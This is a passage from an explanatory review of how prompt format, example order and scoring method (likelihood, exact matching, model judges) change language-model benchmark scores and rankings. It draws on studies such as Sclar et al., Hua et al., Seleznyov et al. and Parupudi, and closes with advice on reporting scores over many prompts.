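| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 |
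| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

For three of the four models, scores varied more with the longest prompts than with 16 examples, while for Qwen3-14B the variation stayed about the same. But a standard deviation from only five orders is very uncertain. By the usual test for comparing two variances, even the increase from 0.83 to 1.58 could easily be chance. The trend also depends on where the solutions in the examples came from. When the model had generated them itself, the standard deviation was lower with the longest prompts than with the shortest in three of the four models.

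Chung and colleagues explain the trend by comparing the prompt to a course of lessons, in which an abrupt change of topic makes the next lesson harder to follow. To test this, they turned each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and treated an order as a path through those points. They put the same examples in two orders, one whose path turned gently and one whose path turned sharply.

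The test included GPT-5.2, a full-size commercial model. With 16 geometry examples, it scored 80.4% with the gentle path and 72.7% with the sharp one. With 128 examples, the scores were 75.1% and 74.5%. This is good evidence that order could still matter in a strong model, but in geometry the effect shrank as the prompt grew. In number theory, the gap was 2.4 points with 16 examples and 3.2 with 128. The claim that order matters more in longer reasoning prompts therefore holds for some models and tasks, and it needs to be tested with far more than five orders.

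### What a low score or a best score shows about ability

A low score under one order doesn't show that a model can't do the task. A tester who tried only one of the bad orders on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 would have concluded that it couldn't tell a good review from a bad one. Low scores under all 24 orders are stronger evidence of inability, though another format or other examples might still raise the score.

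The best order's score tends to overstate its true accuracy, because the highest of many scores is usually partly luck. Suppose a model is guessing, so that every order has a true accuracy of 50%, and the test has 500 questions. Each measured score then has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points. The highest of 24 independent scores is on average about 1.95 standard deviations above the mean, so the best order would appear to score about 54.4%. With 256 questions, as in the experiments of Lu and colleagues, it would appear to score about 56.1%. In practice, different orders tend to get many of the same questions right, which makes the scores less independent and the inflation smaller.

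Picking one of 24 orders can't explain a score of 85%, because the choice amounts to fewer than five yes/no decisions, far too few to encode the labels of 256 reviews. A model that scores 85% under some order must be able to tell positive reviews from negative ones, at least with those four examples in its prompt.

The same calculation gives no sign that the smallest GPT-2 can do Subj. Its best four of 24 orders averaged 55.2%, and they would have averaged about 54.5% if the model had been guessing.

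A tester can remove the inflation by choosing the order on one set of labelled cases and testing it on another. But the labels used to choose the order still contribute to the score. Li and colleagues used 1,000 labelled questions to choose orders for prompts of 8 to 28 examples. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, argue that results obtained this way don't count as few-shot learning, and that the fair comparison is with a model trained on all the labelled cases, including those used to choose the prompt.

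In their own experiment, they chose the wording of prompts for factual recall and averaged the results over all 120 orders of five examples. Accuracy was 5 to 7 points lower when they chose the wording with only those five examples than when they chose it with held-out labels. Choosing with the five examples closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best one, and it often led to a wording that was worse than average.

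## Benchmarks rerun with different formats and scoring methods

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of format by changing only the template and keeping the instruction, the examples and their order fixed. Their best-known result is a 76-point spread in the scores of the base model Llama 2 13B on a single task.

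A small grammar generates prompt formats that look different but mean the same thing. Each format is a row of fields, and each field has a name such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same fields with the same names in the same arrangement. A program can vary the capitalization, the separators, the spaces or line breaks between fields, and the numbering of any options. It never swaps a name for a synonym, and extra rules exclude layouts that nobody would write.

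Sclar and colleagues sampled ten prompt formats for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and mostly scored answers by likelihood. The median spread was 7.5 points, about a tenth of the widely cited figure. But a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every Llama 2 setting.

In one task, the model must identify which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contains. Replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing among four labels gives about 25%, so a lack of ability alone doesn't explain the 4.3%. Answer bias is a likely cause, because a model that gives every passage the same label scores that label's share of the test, which can be tiny if the label is rare.

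Ten formats may miss the best and worst ones, so Sclar and colleagues also searched 320 formats per task. Running all of them on 2,500 test cases would take 800,000 answers. Their search method, FormatSpread, tries formats on small batches of test cases and runs more on those that still have a good chance of being the best, then does the same for the worst. It came within two points of the true spread using 5% of the answers. With one example in the prompt, Llama 2 70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 6.4 and 56.2. The 17.1-point spread comes from many more formats than the earlier 7.5-point spread, so the two can't be compared.

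No format was good in general. When Sclar and colleagues changed one feature of a format and then another, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as expected by chance. Comparisons between models also depended on the format. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led by at least two points with one format, the other led by at least two points with a different format 14% of the time.

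### Written answers marked by another model

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this instability comes from the scoring rather than the models. They tested seven instruction-trained models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. The multiple-choice templates contain no examples and differ in the wording of the instruction, the option labels and the reply format they request. They scored the four open models by likelihood on the multiple-choice questions. They also had all seven models write an answer and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether it matched the correct one.

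On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B scored between 25% (chance level) and 90% under likelihood scoring, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge marked the model's written answers instead, the mean was 90.3% and the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

The templates may explain this. Some require a reply such as "I have chosen option [choice]", so the natural next token is "I". Likelihood scoring compares the options at that position, before the model would name one.

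Rankings also became steadier. Among the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates (Spearman's ρ) rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50, so the order of these models still depended a good deal on the template. With the three commercial models included, the judged correlation on GPQA was 0.90, probably because the commercial models were well ahead of the open ones and models that far apart rarely swap places.

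A judge isn't always necessary. For the mathematics benchmark MATH, Hua and colleagues used a program that extracts the final answer and checks whether it is algebraically equal to the correct one, and rankings were as steady as with the judge. A judge can also bring its own bias, as Ahmad and colleagues found when they changed the examples in a judge's prompt. But in Hua and colleagues' study, three students marked 50 questions under all 12 templates for each benchmark, and their majority verdicts agreed closely with Gemini's.

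By the students' marks, the answers to 27% of the questions were right with some templates and wrong with others. The figure was 12% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, and 48% on GPQA. These changes largely cancel out in the average score, but they matter to anyone who relies on a single answer. Hua and colleagues read the same marks as evidence of stability, which is fair for benchmark scores but less so for individual questions. Their results also don't show whether example order matters, because the multiple-choice prompts had no examples and on MATH the examples changed together with the wording.

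### Why exact matching can be worse than likelihood scoring

Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about likelihood scoring. They tested eight open models with 1 to 9 billion weights on 52 tasks from the collection that Sclar and colleagues had used, with two fixed examples in every prompt. All eight models varied more between formats under generation scoring with exact matching than under likelihood scoring. These are four of them, with accuracy and standard deviation averaged over the tasks:

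| Model | Exact matching: accuracy | Standard deviation | Likelihood scoring: accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 16 | 66% | 1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63% | 7 | 67% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 5.5 | 63% | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 46% | 5.5 | 46% | 4.5 |

Sclar and colleagues had seen the same difference between scoring methods. A single small format change moved accuracy by at least five points in 24% of cases when they scored by matching the start of the model's written answer, and in 11% of cases when they scored by likelihood.

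The two studies don't contradict each other, because Seleznyov and colleagues didn't use a judge and Hua and colleagues didn't try exact matching on multiple-choice questions. Both sets of results fit if scores are steadiest with a judge, least steady with exact matching and somewhere in between with likelihood scoring.

The prompts also matter. Gemma 2 9B is in both studies, and its standard deviation under likelihood scoring was 28 points in one and 1.5 in the other. The tasks differ and the 12 templates vary more than the punctuation changes do, which would explain some of the gap. But Seleznyov and colleagues also put two examples in each prompt, in the same format as the new case and each ending with a label. This makes a label the natural next thing to write, so comparing label probabilities at that point makes sense.

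This ordering may not hold for long answers. On school mathematics problems with written-out solutions, Seleznyov and colleagues found that one way of generating an answer could be twice as sensitive to format as another, and that which was less sensitive depended on the model.

### Calibration with real test cases

Seleznyov and colleagues also compared several remedies for format sensitivity. The best of those that need no training was batch calibration, which *Batch Calibration* introduced in 2023. Like contextual calibration, it estimates the model's bias towards each label and removes it, but it uses a batch of real, unlabelled test cases instead of an empty input. For a batch of *B* cases, the corrected answer to case *x* is the label *y* with the highest value of

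log P(*y* | *x*) − (1/*B*) Σ log P(*y* | *x*ᵢ)

The second term is the label's average log-probability over the batch. In an invented example, a model gives four reviews Positive probabilities of 90, 80, 70 and 60%, so without the correction it labels all four Positive. The correction moves the cut-off to about 77%, which changes the last two labels to Negative. This makes every answer right if only the last two reviews are negative, but introduces two errors if all four are positive.

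Batch calibration raised average accuracy for all eight models and significantly reduced the spread for six. Seleznyov and colleagues then removed examples from the test sets until one class made up 90% of each. They ranked five methods by a measure that doesn't reward always guessing the common class, with 1 as the best rank. Batch calibration's average rank worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, while the plain two-example prompt, which leaves the model's probabilities unadjusted, improved from 2.9 to 2.7 and overtook it.

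### GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3

Larger models were much steadier. Seleznyov and colleagues ran two leading models of early 2025, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, on ten of the tasks:

| Model | Accuracy | Standard deviation over formats | Mean spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 5.2 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5% | 5.8 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 1.0 | 3.2 |

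GPT-4.1 was barely more accurate than Qwen on these tasks, but its spread was about a sixth as large, so its accuracy doesn't explain the smaller spread. On a few individual tasks, the two large models still had spreads of 8 to 10 points.

As with example orders, part of a three-point spread between formats is probably noise. If ten formats were equally good and any two gave different results on 10% of 1,000 questions, chance alone would produce a spread of about two points, but not one of 8 to 10 points.

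Batch calibration needs label probabilities, which commercial services don't always provide. As a substitute, Seleznyov and colleagues asked each question in several formats and took the most common answer. This lowered the mean spread to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3 and left accuracy almost unchanged. It also multiplies the number of queries by the number of formats.

### One benchmark, 26 set-ups

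The range of 31% to 89% that Parupudi reported is for Gemma 4 31B, one of 12 open models that answered the same 3,679 four-option questions in 26 zero-shot set-ups. Twenty-four of the set-ups use generation scoring and combine four formats with six orders of the options. The other two use likelihood scoring and show no list of options.

Most of the range would remain if a reader dropped the two likelihood-scored set-ups because they consider that method unsuitable for instruction-trained models. In one set-up with numbered options, the second-best model scored 52.5% and Gemma 4 31B ranked below it, so Gemma's scores under generation scoring alone range over at least 36 points.

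The drop in scores with numbered options may have little to do with the model's scientific or general knowledge. The main lettered format includes the instruction to answer "with the letter only", whereas the numbered one ends in "Answer (1-4):". Parupudi's software cut every reply off after eight tokens, searched it for a digit from 1 to 4, and marked it wrong if there was none. A model that explained itself first, or named the option in words, would lose the point. Parupudi's analysis doesn't separate unreadable replies from wrong choices, so these scores don't show how many points a judge would restore.

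Parupudi concludes that scoring method matters more than format or option order. On average, models answered 60% of the questions correctly under all six option orders, 40% under all four generation formats, and 31% under both generation and likelihood scoring. But the likelihood set-ups also leave out the options, and a question such as "Which of these is a mammal?" is hard to answer without them. The 31% therefore reflects a change in the task as well as in the scoring.

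The set-up also affected which model won. Gemma 4 31B came first in 16 set-ups and Qwen3 14B in eight. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B each came first once, by one and three questions respectively, which is effectively a tie. Gemma won all 12 set-ups that labelled the options with plain or bracketed letters, and Qwen won all six that used numbers, with at least 91 questions between the two models each time. Across all the models, Kendall's τ between the ranking in the standard set-up and those in the others averaged 0.42, which means that about 29% of the pairs of models changed order.

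Parupudi also makes the stronger claim that the order of neighbouring models in a ranking depends almost entirely on fragile questions. A question is fragile for a model if the model answers it correctly in some set-ups and incorrectly in others. On questions that were stable for both models, each neighbouring pair tied or differed by one question.

This result follows largely from the definition. If a model doesn't know an answer and guesses independently among four options, its chance of being wrong all 26 times is (3/4)²⁶, or about 1 in 1,800. Nearly every question a model can't answer will therefore look fragile. Real guesses aren't independent, so some questions stay wrong every time, but the stable set still leaves out most of the questions that one model can answer and its neighbour can't. The changes in which model wins are better evidence that the set-up matters.

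### Prompts with examples, and questions of opinion

All 26 of those set-ups are zero-shot, and adding examples usually makes scores less sensitive to format. In *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) combined six ways of labelling options, seven separators, six option orders and 13 instructions, and tested each combination with no examples and with five. They ran the resulting 6,552 prompts per question on small open models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Five examples narrowed the range of scores, but it stayed above 20 points on every data set they compared. The examples hardly helped on Social IQa, a test about everyday social situations.

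Their most extreme range, from 1% to 99% for an OLMo model on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, may reflect a strong bias towards one answer position, so it is weak evidence about the effects of punctuation or wording. One of the six option orders always puts the correct answer first. A model that always picks the first option would get full marks with that order and close to zero with one that always puts the correct answer elsewhere.

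A model's answers can be even less stable when the questions have no correct answer. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, asked models from four families factual questions and survey questions about values and politics. They measured how often a model gave its own most common answer when the prompt changed. When the layout changed, models did so 87% of the time on factual questions and 74% on survey questions. When words were replaced with near-synonyms, the rates were almost equal, at 94% and 93%. Changing the order of the options had the largest effect on both. A model's reply to one version of a survey question is therefore poor evidence of a settled political view.

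### Reporting scores over many prompts

Sclar and colleagues recommended in 2023 that researchers report a range of scores over plausible formats. Parupudi credits Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) with a related argument about instructions, that one prompt gives a single point from a distribution of scores and researchers should publish the whole distribution.

A small number of prompts is often enough for a useful average. If the formats are a random sample, the standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of formats. With ten formats and the standard deviations that Seleznyov and colleagues measured, the standard error is about 1.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.3 for GPT-4.1, excluding the uncertainty from the limited number of questions. Hua and colleagues found that 12 templates gave nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge as more than 100.

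To compare two models, a tester should run both with the same prompts and compare their scores for each one, because the models' score ranges can hide a consistent difference. If one model scores 60 to 80% and another 57 to 77%, the ranges mostly overlap, yet the first model may be three points ahead with every prompt.

Benchmark reports should also state the scoring method, including the rule for extracting an answer and the limit on its length. Strict matching makes sense when other software has to read the output, because a correct answer in the wrong form would fail there too. For measuring knowledge, a judge or a well-built answer checker is usually better. Someone building a product around one prompt has less need for a distribution of scores across formats, and Sclar and colleagues accept a single format in that case if it works well enough in the finished system.
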